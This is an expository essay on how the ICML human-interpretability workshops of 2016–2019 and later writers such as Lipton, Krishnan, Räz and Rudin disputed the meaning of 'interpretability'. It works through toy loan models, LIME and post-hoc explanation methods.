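# What "interpretability" means: the disputes at the ICML human-interpretability workshops, 2016–2019, and what later mechanistic work did with them

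## The ICML workshops on human interpretability and the models they discussed

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the study of how people can understand what a trained model does and why. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The most accurate models are often the hardest to understand. Between 2016 and 2019, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual meetings, hosted four workshops on interpretability. The first three were called the Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI).

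Workshop participants agreed more about the problem with black-box models than about what interpretability meant. In the 2017 announcement, *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, the organisers pointed to doctors choosing treatments and judges passing sentences with the help of predictive models whose black-box nature "offers little comfort to decision makers". Zachary Lipton argued at the first workshop, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. A year later, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined it as the ability to explain something to a person in understandable terms. They separately proposed a scheme for testing it.

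### The models

Most of the workshop papers concern supervised models, which learn from examples that come with the right answer, then predict the answer for new cases. A bank might train one on its past loans, with each borrower's income and debt as the input features and whether the borrower repaid as the answer.

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Suppose the bank measures income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars, computes 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt, and lends if the score is above zero. A borrower with an income of 6 and a debt of 2 scores 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 and gets the loan. A reader can see from the formula that each additional $10,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.8.

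A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. For example, a lender might refuse a loan if the debt is above 3, and otherwise lend only if the income is above 4. A rule list sets out similar logic as a single column of if-then statements. Practitioners often get better predictions from a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees. Some ensembles have hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to follow the questions.

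A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of whatever reaches it and then applies a simple function, for instance turning negative results into zero. Here is a network with two such units, working on the same borrower:

- First unit: max(0, income − 2 × debt) = max(0, 6 − 4) = 2
- Second unit: max(0, 2 × debt − 0.5 × income) = max(0, 4 − 3) = 1
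- Score: 1 × 2 − 1.5 × 1 = 0.5

The fixed multipliers are the network's weights, which are set during training and are then the same for every borrower. The values 2 and 1 that the units produce are activations, which change from borrower to borrower. Even in this toy network, it takes a moment to describe the second unit in words (roughly, high debt relative to income), and large networks have billions of weights.

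The gradient measures how fast the output moves when each input moves a little. Raise this borrower's income from 6 to 6.1 and the network's score goes from 0.5 to 0.675, a rate of 1.75. Raise the debt from 2 to 2.1 and the score drops to 0, a rate of −5. The gradient is that pair of numbers, and it holds only in the neighbourhood of this borrower: for someone with an income of 10 and a debt of 1, the second unit's activation is zero and the gradient is 1 and −2. The linear model's gradient is 0.5 and −0.8 for everybody, which is a good part of what makes linear models easy to read. (Training relies on gradients as well, but with respect to the weights: the training program repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error.)

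For a network that classifies photographs, the input features are pixels, so the gradient has a value for every pixel. Brightening each pixel according to the size of its value produces a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an input that some method identifies as important to the output. If a network labels a photograph "dog" and the bright pixels lie on the grass, a viewer may suspect that the network has learned to recognise lawns. Saliency maps can also be made with methods other than plain gradients.

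Researchers can also study a model without looking inside it. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), another paper from the first workshop, describes two ways to do this, which can be combined. One is to train a readable model, called a surrogate, on the black box's predictions. The other is to perturb the inputs and see how the predictions change. The bank could run its network on ten thousand invented borrowers and fit a small decision tree to the predictions. Saliency maps and surrogates are both post-hoc explanations, meaning that researchers extract them from a model after it has been trained.

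### New York, Sydney and Stockholm, 2016–2018

Been Kim, then at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, organised the first workshop with Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM's Watson research centre. It took place in New York on 23 June 2016. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) lists the invited speakers as Susan Athey, Rich Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach. Athey is an economist, Feldman is a psychologist who studies how people learn concepts, and Caruana had built readable models of pneumonia risk.

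ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists eleven other workshops that day, two of which touched on related questions. Liang co-organised one, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, with Adrian Weller of Cambridge and two researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The other was about visualising deep networks, and ICML's *2016 Workshop on Visualization for Deep Learning* (2016) lists Christopher Olah, then at Google, among its invited speakers. Olah later helped found mechanistic interpretability. So in 2016 the same conference already had separate workshops on what goes on inside networks and on what people can understand.

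Weller joined the organisers for the 2017 workshop, held in Sydney on 10 August. That year's call listed ten topics, starting with "Quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability". Quantifying interpretability means assigning it a number, so that one can say how much more interpretable one model is than another. Axiomatizing it means stating conditions that any acceptable definition must meet and working out what follows from them. The organisers evidently thought interpretability might become a quantity with a theory behind it, as probability had. Later topics included the psychology of concept learning, rule learning, visual analytics, causality, and the interpretation of black boxes, "including deep neural networks".

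The workshop programme from ICML (2017) opens with a talk by Amit Dhurandhar and three co-authors, presenting a formal definition of interpretability relative to a target that "may or may not be a human". David Sontag, Pang Wei Koh and Tony Jebara gave the invited talks. Jebara, whose examples came from Netflix, linked interpretability to causality, saying that people expect the relationships in a model to be causal, and that a model that predicts well from passively gathered data can fail once someone intervenes on its inputs. Jebara added that causal models can be simpler than purely predictive ones. Jebara, Kim, Varshney and Bernhard Schölkopf then sat on a panel moderated by Weller.

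At the third workshop, held in Stockholm on 14 July 2018, Cynthia Rudin gave an invited talk on algorithms for building interpretable models. Barbara Engelhardt gave another, and Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg gave a third together. Rudin, Wattenberg and Wallach formed the closing panel, "Machine Learning that Matters Now". ICML's call that year invited position papers, works in progress and descriptions of open problems, each four to six pages long. The proceedings were non-archival, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere, and some did. Much of the workshops' output was therefore short and provisional, better suited to proposing a definition than to settling one.

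The 2016 proceedings held 24 papers. Kim, Malioutov and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, collected nine more, and Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018), in *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, collected 17. A rough sort of the 26 papers from the later two years, going by titles and abstracts, looks like this:

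| Kind of paper | 2017 | 2018 | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, theory and position papers | 2 | 3 | Weller on settings where transparency may do harm |
| Models built to be readable | 2 | 2 | Short, varied sets of classification rules |
| Surrogates and other simple stand-ins for a black box | 2 | 3 | A small tree fitted around a single decision |
| Saliency maps and feature importance | 2 | 5 | Importance scores for tree ensembles |
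| Everything else | 1 | 4 | An experiment on whether a model's stated accuracy changes people's trust in it |

The categories overlap, and another reader might classify three or four papers differently. Twelve of the 26 explain a black box from outside or score its input features, and four build models that are readable in the first place. Only five are mainly about what interpretability is or why anyone should want it, so even at workshops devoted to the subject, most contributors took the word's meaning for granted and worked on methods. Two of the 2018 papers on feature importance tested existing explanation methods instead of proposing new ones.

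### Long Beach, 2019

The fourth workshop merged with one on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)*, held in Long Beach, California, on 14 June 2019. Kim, Varshney and Weller were now part of a larger group of organisers. The topic list still included sparsity, rule learning and black-box models, but no longer included quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability. The invited speakers were James Philbin, Sanja Fidler, Bryan Catanzaro, Yisong Yue and Vittorio Ferrari.

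The early afternoon covered interpretability, with an hour of contributed talks and then a longer discussion, led by Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley, of California's Senate Bill 10. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (We Robot, 2019) explains that the state passed the law in August 2018 to abolish money bail and partly replace it with algorithmic risk assessment. Each county would have to rate every arrested person as a low, medium or high risk of missing court or committing a dangerous crime. According to the digital-rights group EFF, which opposed the law, people rated high risk would be held until arraignment, their first court hearing. When the workshop met, the law was on hold pending a referendum. Voters rejected it in November 2020, and it never took effect.

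No full list of that year's interpretability papers seems to be available, and ICML's entry for the session, *Interpretability Contributed Talks* (2019), lists none. At least two papers have the workshop's name in their footers, and both bear on what an explanation should be.

The first is about counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest change that would have altered a decision. For example, a refused borrower might learn that the loan would have been approved with a debt of 1.5. Such methods can also give impossible advice, such as to earn a negative salary, so *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes three conditions for a sensible explanation.

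*Proximity* requires the counterfactual to resemble a real case. The score is based on the nearest training example that the model correctly places in the counterfactual's class. It is the distance from the counterfactual to that example, divided by the distance from that example to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A value near 1 means the counterfactual is about as close to real data as real examples are to each other. On a two-dimensional version of the standard iris flower dataset, one method's counterfactual for a particular flower scored 0.82 and another's scored 12.98.

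*Connectedness* requires a path of small steps from the counterfactual to a real example of the same class, with the model's prediction unchanged at every step. Without such a path, the counterfactual may lie in an isolated region where the model predicts that class but had no training data. Laugel and colleagues deliberately tuned a classifier to form such regions on a toy dataset, and 17.8% of the counterfactuals then failed the condition. The result shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is in practice.

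Laugel and colleagues had more trouble with *stability*, the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. Two similar borrowers may need different explanations because the model treats them differently, and a method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable even if that explanation were wrong. They concluded that stability still had no proper definition. Researchers were evidently still trying to quantify interpretability after the call for papers had stopped listing it as a topic.

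The other paper, *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019), took the much more direct route of training models on explanations supplied by people. Ordinary supervised learning estimates p(y|x), the probability of an answer y given an input x. Codella, Hind and colleagues added an explanation e to every training example and estimated p(y, e|x), so that the model outputs an answer and an explanation together. In one test, the inputs were about 5,000 chemical properties of each of 476 molecules, the answer was how pleasant the molecule smells, and the explanation was a set of 19 other ratings, such as "musky" or "burnt". In another, the model diagnosed skin lesions from images, and the explanation was which of 47 groups of similar-looking lesions an image belonged to. They reported that models can learn to give such explanations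 reliably, and that the extra training sometimes also improves the answers.

An advantage of this set-up is that researchers can mark explanations right or wrong, as they do labels. But the mark measures whether an explanation agrees with what a person supplied. A model that reached its diagnosis some other way and produced the same explanation as a separate output would score just as high.

The merged workshops split in 2020. ICML hosted a fifth WHI under the old name, with Kim, Varshney and Weller again among the organisers, and Human in the Loop Learning continued as a separate workshop.

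### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by the computations its internal parts perform. In the two-unit network above, that would mean working out from the weights and activations that the second unit responds to debt that is high relative to income, and that the score subtracts that unit's output. The field took shape around 2020, in work by Olah and others on image-recognition networks, and soon moved on to language models, though people have since used "mechanistic" in more than one sense. The announcement for *Foundations of Interpretability*, a 2026 workshop at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, places the field after two earlier waves, the expert systems of the 1980s and the inherently interpretable models of the 2000s. The field's first academic workshop, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening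 at ICML 2024* (2024), also took place at ICML, eight years after the meeting in New York.

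## Lipton's 2016 argument that interpretability has no agreed meaning

Zachary Lipton began the argument with linear models in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, published by KDnuggets in 2015. Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, questioned the common view that simple statistical models are readable and neural networks are black boxes, and asked what happens to that readability when a linear model has a million input features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the 2016 workshop paper, turned from linear models to the word "interpretability" itself. Lipton revised the paper in 2017 and again for a magazine in 2018, and parts of the argument come from those revisions.

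### The dilemma

Researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined. To find out which, Lipton examined why researchers wanted interpretability and what methods they proposed for achieving it. If researchers shared a definition, they should have agreed to some extent on both. Lipton found that the reasons and the methods both varied widely and sometimes conflicted, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

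Lipton also argued that people ask for interpretability when they have goals they can't yet formalise. The usual test of a supervised model compares its predictions with the right answers on cases kept out of training. Someone who has seen the score and still wants an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. An employer, for example, may want a hiring model to pick productive people and also to be ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a formula for a training program to maximise. Different people have different goals of this kind, which would explain why the word has so many meanings.

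### Five motives

The workshop version of Lipton's paper listed four motives for interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, and informativeness. A later version added fair and ethical decisions. One medical model shows how much these motives differ. Rich Caruana and colleagues had described a model that predicted whether pneumonia patients would die, and it gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, presumably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, asthma patients would lose the extra treatment, and the predictions would no longer be accurate.

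Lipton used this case to illustrate *transferability*, a model's ability to keep working when conditions change, including when its own use changes them. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the patients in the test had received the same extra care as those in the training data. Lipton's 2018 version adds an example from credit scoring to show that a readable model can still transfer badly. The American company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, and gave interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending.

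The other four motives require different things, even from the same pneumonia model. *Trust* might mean confidence that the model is accurate, in which case a good test score is enough and interpretation adds nothing. It might also mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control to it. Lipton pointed out that when handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it gets wrong only the cases that doctors also get wrong, the hospital loses nothing by relying on it.

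*Causality* is the hope that a model will reveal what causes an outcome. Supervised models learn associations, and a reader who mistook these for causes could conclude, for example, that asthma protects people from pneumonia. Lipton acknowledged that such associations can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

*Informativeness* matters when a person makes the final decision. A doctor might want to see the records of similar patients alongside a model's risk score. The records could be useful even if they revealed nothing about how the model worked.

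Lipton's example for *fairness* was predicting whether people will reoffend, where a high accuracy score gives little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race. He also complained that hardly any interpretability research dealt with contestability, a person's ability to challenge a decision.

A list of similar patients might satisfy a doctor who wants more information, but it would do little for a hospital that needs to know whether the model will still work if treatment changes. Calling the model "interpretable" doesn't specify which of these needs it meets.

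### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorted the methods into two broad groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from the model after training. Transparency comes at three levels.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thought that most people could manage a linear model with 20 weights and that few would say anyone can hold a thousand in mind at once. The 2018 version separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A full decision tree with 20 levels of questions has about a million end points, but a prediction for one borrower uses only 20 questions.

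*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". This requirement rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, even if their arithmetic is simple.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear models, training provably converges to a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton wrote that deep learning had no such guarantee, although its training methods worked very well in practice.

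Humans have none of the three. People can't trace the calculations in their own brains, and how they explain a decision may be quite separate from how they made it. Anyone who considers human decision-makers interpretable must therefore mean post-hoc explanation. Lipton took this as a sign that two popular notions of interpretability contradict each other.

Lipton describes four kinds of post-hoc explanation. For *text explanations*, researchers may train a second model to describe the first one's behaviour in words. Samantha Krening and colleagues trained one on explanations from people playing a game, and Lipton warned that its output might be plausible without being faithful. *Visualisation* includes altering an image to excite chosen units in a network, which in one well-known case filled the picture with dog faces. *Local explanations* cover a single prediction and include saliency maps,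 which can change a great deal when one pixel changes. *Explanation by example* presents the cases that produce activations inside the model most similar to those of the case being explained.

Lipton noted that the division between the two groups is not absolute. Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec, for instance, built a recommendation system that learned from both ratings and review text, so training itself produced words describing each hidden factor. In the workshop version, Lipton classed this as a text explanation but called it "not fully post-hoc". Mechanistic research later blurred the division further, because it begins after training but studies how the model works.

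### Linear models and neural networks

With these distinctions in hand, Lipton returned to the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. The answer depends on the sense of the word:

| Sense of "interpretable" | Linear model | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | Only with few inputs | Only if very small |
| Decomposable | Yes, unless the inputs are heavily engineered | Inputs are often raw and meaningful, but single weights rarely are |
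| Algorithmically transparent | Yes | No |
| Open to post-hoc explanation | Yes, but with less to work on | Yes, with rich learned representations to visualise or describe |

As an example of the first row, suppose a person needs five seconds for each multiplication and no time for additions. Working through a linear model with 10,000 inputs then takes 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. A network with two inputs and three hidden units has nine weights (six into the hidden units and three out of them) and takes 45 seconds. If "interpretable" means "simulatable", this network is far more interpretable than this linear model.

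The comparison is a little unfair because the two models have different inputs. With all 10,000 inputs, the same three-unit network would need 30,003 multiplications, which would take nearly 42 hours. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argued more generally that every kind of model becomes harder to grasp as it gets more inputs, so size is not a problem specific to linear models. Räz also noted that a linear model has a constant gradient at any size, so anyone who knows how its output responds to changes in the inputs at one point knows how it responds everywhere.

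Lipton's better argument concerned a linear model's inputs rather than its size. A linear model on raw inputs may be much less accurate than a neural network, and to catch up it often needs inputs that experts have combined and transformed by hand. Those inputs are hard to understand, even though the model's weights are easy to read. In earlier work on clinical records, Lipton and two colleagues had found that linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with such inputs.

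A linear model that fits the data badly can also mislead its readers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes an experiment with mortality data in which a correct model would depend only on age and body-mass index. When the true relationship became moderately non-linear, the linear model put weight on irrelevant inputs. This could happen even when it was as accurate as an ensemble of trees, so the ensemble showed more reliably which inputs mattered.

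Single decision trees are also less readable than their reputation suggests. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reviews work showing that the path through a tree can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions. Suppose the lender's tree described earlier, which refuses any debt above 3, tested income first. A borrower with an income of 6 and a debt of 5 would get the path "income above 4, debt above 3, refuse". The debt alone determines the refusal, but a borrower who read the path as an explanation might think their income had counted against them.

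### The vaccination coefficient

Lipton objected to decomposability because a weight can seem to have an obvious meaning and still change when other inputs are added or removed. In his example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

An invented example shows how adding an input can flip the sign of a weight. Suppose there are 1,000 old people, of whom 800 are vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, of whom 200 are. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the rates are 1% and 2%. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups. But most of the vaccinated people are old, so overall 8.2% of them catch flu, against 5.6% of the unvaccinated. A linear model whose only input is vaccination status gives vaccination a weight of +2.6 percentage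 points. If the model also has an input for old age, the weight becomes −5.5.

In the 2015 post, Lipton had described the same problem in a model of diabetes. If the inputs include both sugar intake and blood glucose, training shifts the positive weight one would expect on sugar intake to blood glucose, a much better predictor. With thousands of correlated inputs, some weights may well have the opposite sign from what intuition suggests.

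Räz accepted that this is a real problem but argued that it lies in understanding something *with* a model, which means using the model to learn about the world. Understanding the model itself means grasping the function it computes. A person who knows that the first flu model adds 2.6 points for vaccination understands that model, but would be mistaken to conclude that vaccines cause flu.

Räz's distinction is sound, and it supports the view that people can understand linear models. It helps less with Lipton's causal motive. Someone who wants an interpretable model in order to learn about flu needs the second kind of understanding, and is the most likely to be misled by a weight that looks clear. Räz's reply therefore mostly adds another distinction to Lipton's list.

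### The two demands

Lipton asked that anyone who claims a model is interpretable fix a specific definition. If the definition is a form of transparency, researchers can show directly that the model satisfies it. He also asked that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. A hospital supplier whose pneumonia model comes with explanations would have to say what they are for, such as helping doctors notice when the model has learned a pattern that depends on current treatment, and then show that they do this.

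The second demand is stricter because post-hoc explanations can mislead. Lipton compared them to the reasons colleges give for admissions decisions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" can disguise discrimination. A researcher who adjusts explanations until people like them may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but false ones. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says more bluntly that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by just asking people which explanations they preferred. Researchers began testing for misleading saliency maps that same year.

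Lipton also argued that choosing a transparent model can mean giving up accuracy. A hospital might use a simple model to gain its doctors' trust, when a more accurate one would have saved more patients. Lipton wanted people who make this choice to check that they aren't merely prejudiced against new methods, though he didn't say that accuracy should always come first.

Stating an objective requires knowing what people want, and Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, argued that researchers had rarely asked. The title quotes an imaginary researcher who needs interpretable models because doctors refuse to accept a diagnosis on a neural network's output alone. Lipton asked what exactly the doctors would not accept, and whether any model could give them what they wanted. If borrowers insist that whoever judges them must understand what a loan is, no technique for interpreting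 a supervised model will satisfy them. Some complaints about neural networks also apply to every supervised model, since even a linear model is no better at distinguishing essential correlations from spurious ones.

### Does the word need one definition?

The opening dilemma leaves out the possibility that a general word with no single precise meaning can still have precise varieties. Concrete, for example, has high strength under compression and low strength under tension. Engineers must account for the difference to build a safe bridge, but it doesn't make "strength" a confused idea. Lipton's own taxonomy suggests that interpretability may be similar, since simulatability and algorithmic transparency each have a fairly clear meaning. Finding many meanings in the literature is therefore not enough to show that researchers were confused.

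The stronger evidence is that people shift from one meaning to another in the middle of an argument. One such argument is that doctors want interpretable models and linear models are interpretable, so doctors should have linear models. "Interpretable" means something like "able to give reasons" in the first premise and "simple" in the second. Lipton's 2017 essay compared linear models with human decision-makers. A linear model is simple and can perhaps give verbal reasons with a post-hoc method, but it doesn't explain which things in the world its predictions depend on. Human decision-makers are nearly the opposite. Lipton advised moving past the word "interpretable" and deciding which definitions deserve attention.

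The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questioned whether there is an important black-box problem at all. Krishnan argued that defining "interpretable" as "understandable" achieves little because nobody has said what it is to understand an algorithm, so no one can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures the concept. Krishnan also argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get those things. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its approval rates for different groups without examining how the model works. Krishnan recommended describing such problems in terms of the goals themselves.

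Krishnan also doubted that explaining a network's inner workings would justify its decisions. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, compares this to asking people why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan's caution that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

Krishnan's proposal extends Lipton's second demand by suggesting that once the objective is explicit, the word "interpretability" may be unnecessary. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, thought that Krishnan had moved too quickly. They argued that interpretability might be valuable in itself or, like money, might be a means to many ends. The pneumonia model supports the comparison with money. A hospital can check for a problem with asthma patients without interpreting the model, but only if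 someone has already thought of asthma. Krishnan's proposal therefore works best where people can name the danger in advance, whereas reading the model can also reveal problems that nobody knew to look for.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, tried instead to give the word one meaning. They blamed the confusion on researchers who used "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. They argued that neural networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of the philosophy of science. By one of those standards, something is explained when it follows logically from general laws and particular facts. Their example was a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Its classification follows from a list of every pixel value, every weight and the rule for choosing the most probable class. The list would be enormous and almost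 no one could understand it, but in their view it would still be an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues say that people interpret an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand. For example, a network might learn to output the absolute value of its input, h(x) = |x|. Someone interested only in positive inputs can replace this with the simpler rule f(x) = x. The new explanation is *local* relative to the old one because it explains a subset of the same outputs. Other interpretations approximate the original explanation, or restate it exactly in a more familiar form.

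They agreed with Krishnan that the problems behind the black-box complaint have other solutions, but didn't think it followed that philosophers should stop trying to define interpretability, especially when researchers so often confused it with related concepts.

Beisbart and Räz called the resulting distinction between explainability and interpretability rather stipulative. Researchers who want a more interpretable model want to understand the model, and they don't usually have an explanation already that they find too hard. Beisbart and Räz thought it more natural to treat the two terms as meaning the same thing and to define both in terms of understanding.

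Lipton's second demand would also still apply if everyone agreed on a single definition. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is easier to understand than a list of weights, so it is a successful interpretation by Erasmus and colleagues' standard. A doctor could understand it at once and still not know whether asthma protects patients or whether the hospital's treatment does. "Understandable" can mean different things, as Lipton found with "interpretable", and Erasmus and colleagues agreed that it depends partly on who is trying to understand.

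Räz's later work falls between the two camps. Räz compared four kinds of readable model, including linear models and decision trees, and found no uniform notion of interpretability, but thought one could say fairly clearly what it means for each kind. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) proposed sorting the varieties of interpretability by which part of machine learning people want to explain and which part they use to explain it. This approach is close to Lipton's first demand and seems the most defensible, since the general word is harmless as long as each claim specifies the variety.

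Many people still don't specify what they mean by interpretability. In interviews with 15 practitioners for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, and ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses "interpretability" for a model's inner workings and "explainability" for its scientific content. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found the terminology still inconsistent and wrote that this makes explanation methods harder to compare and evaluate.

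Some researchers still want a single formal definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes one, but directly checking whether a model meets it is computationally intractable, so the paper adds assumptions that make the check feasible. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) argues for a mathematical definition and rejects the view, which it attributes to Murphy (2023), that no universal one exists or ever will.

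## Whether explaining a trained black box counts as interpreting it

Lipton treated transparency and post-hoc explanation as two kinds of interpretability, and asked only that researchers say which they meant. Others at the workshops thought researchers had to choose between them. In 2016 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington argued for leaving the model opaque and explaining it from outside. Cynthia Rudin, an invited speaker in 2018, argued later that year that for important decisions people should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes.

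### The case for leaving the model closed

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued that a model simple enough to read is often too simple for the task. For example, a model that judges whether a sentence is favourable has to handle a huge vocabulary and words that reverse the meaning of other words. They doubted that any short list of rules could do this accurately.

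They also saw advantages in keeping the explanation separate from the model. An explanation can be adjusted to how much its reader can take in, which varies widely: one user in the literature found 41 rules overwhelming, while another analysed 29,050. It can use words even if the network represents each word as a long list of numbers. And a company that switches to a better model can keep presenting explanations in the same form.

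The paper also admits some exceptions. A black box could be unacceptable if the law requires exact explanations. Readable models may be preferable when a few carefully engineered inputs make them just as accurate. Explanations of single predictions can contradict one another, since a flexible model may use the same input feature differently from case to case.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had already built a method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting words from a sentence or greying out patches of an image. It runs the black box on every copy, then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The user reads that linear model, which is a surrogate for the black box near that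 case.

The explanation ξ(x) of a case x is the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box and G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. Ω(g) measures how complex the surrogate g is, and L measures how badly g matches f near x. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the full paper on LIME, uses a weighted squared error for L:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

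The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of which words are present. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from x to z and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For text, Ω limits the surrogate to at most K words.

The workshop paper uses the sentence "This is not bad" as an example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose LIME may delete only "not" and "bad", and each deleted word halves the closeness to the original sentence.

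| Text given to the model | Model's probability of "favourable" | Closeness weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| This is not | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| This is bad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| This is | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting linear surrogate is 0.1 + 0.5 × (not) + 0.2 × (bad), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Both words have positive weights, as they did when Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin ran LIME on a real neural network. Positive weights are reasonable near the original sentence, because deleting either word lowers the model's probability. But it would be a mistake to conclude that "bad" raises the probability in general, because in "This is bad" the word lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1.

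The inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, soon recognised this problem. In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), they wrote that it was unclear whether insights from a linear explanation apply to other cases, and proposed if-then rules instead. A rule for this sentence might be "if both 'not' and 'bad' appear, predict favourable", and the reader would at least know when it applies.

*Why Should I Trust You?* reports several tests of LIME. One test treated readable models as black boxes. These models used at most ten words for any prediction, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average.

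Another test used a model that the researchers had deliberately trained badly. Every wolf in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample was small and the flaw was glaring, but the explanations clearly helped more people notice it than the predictions alone had.

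### "Explanations must be wrong"

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected to explaining black boxes at all. A completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, Rudin argued, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

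Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin accepted most of the premise, writing that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a complete description of the model. Rudin is right about a surrogate meant to match the whole model. If a small tree reproduced every decision of the bank's network, the bank could use the tree instead. But a LIME explanation is meant to match the model only near one borrower, so a mismatch for a very different borrower doesn't make it wrong.

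A statement about a model can also be true but leave out almost everything. For the two-unit network described earlier, it is exactly true that raising the borrower's debt from 2 to 2.1 would reduce the score to zero. Rudin separately objected that explanations like this may omit too much to be useful. She showed two saliency maps of one photograph that looked essentially the same, although the first marked the evidence for a husky and the second the evidence for a flute.

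The step from "10% wrong" to "untrustworthy" assumes that nobody can tell which explanations are wrong. LIME can measure how well each surrogate fits the altered copies, so a user could discard the poor fits. That helps only if the model's behavior on the copies reflects its behavior on real cases.

Rudin's other argument is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using entirely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and said COMPAS was racially biased. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin thought COMPAS might well be such a model.

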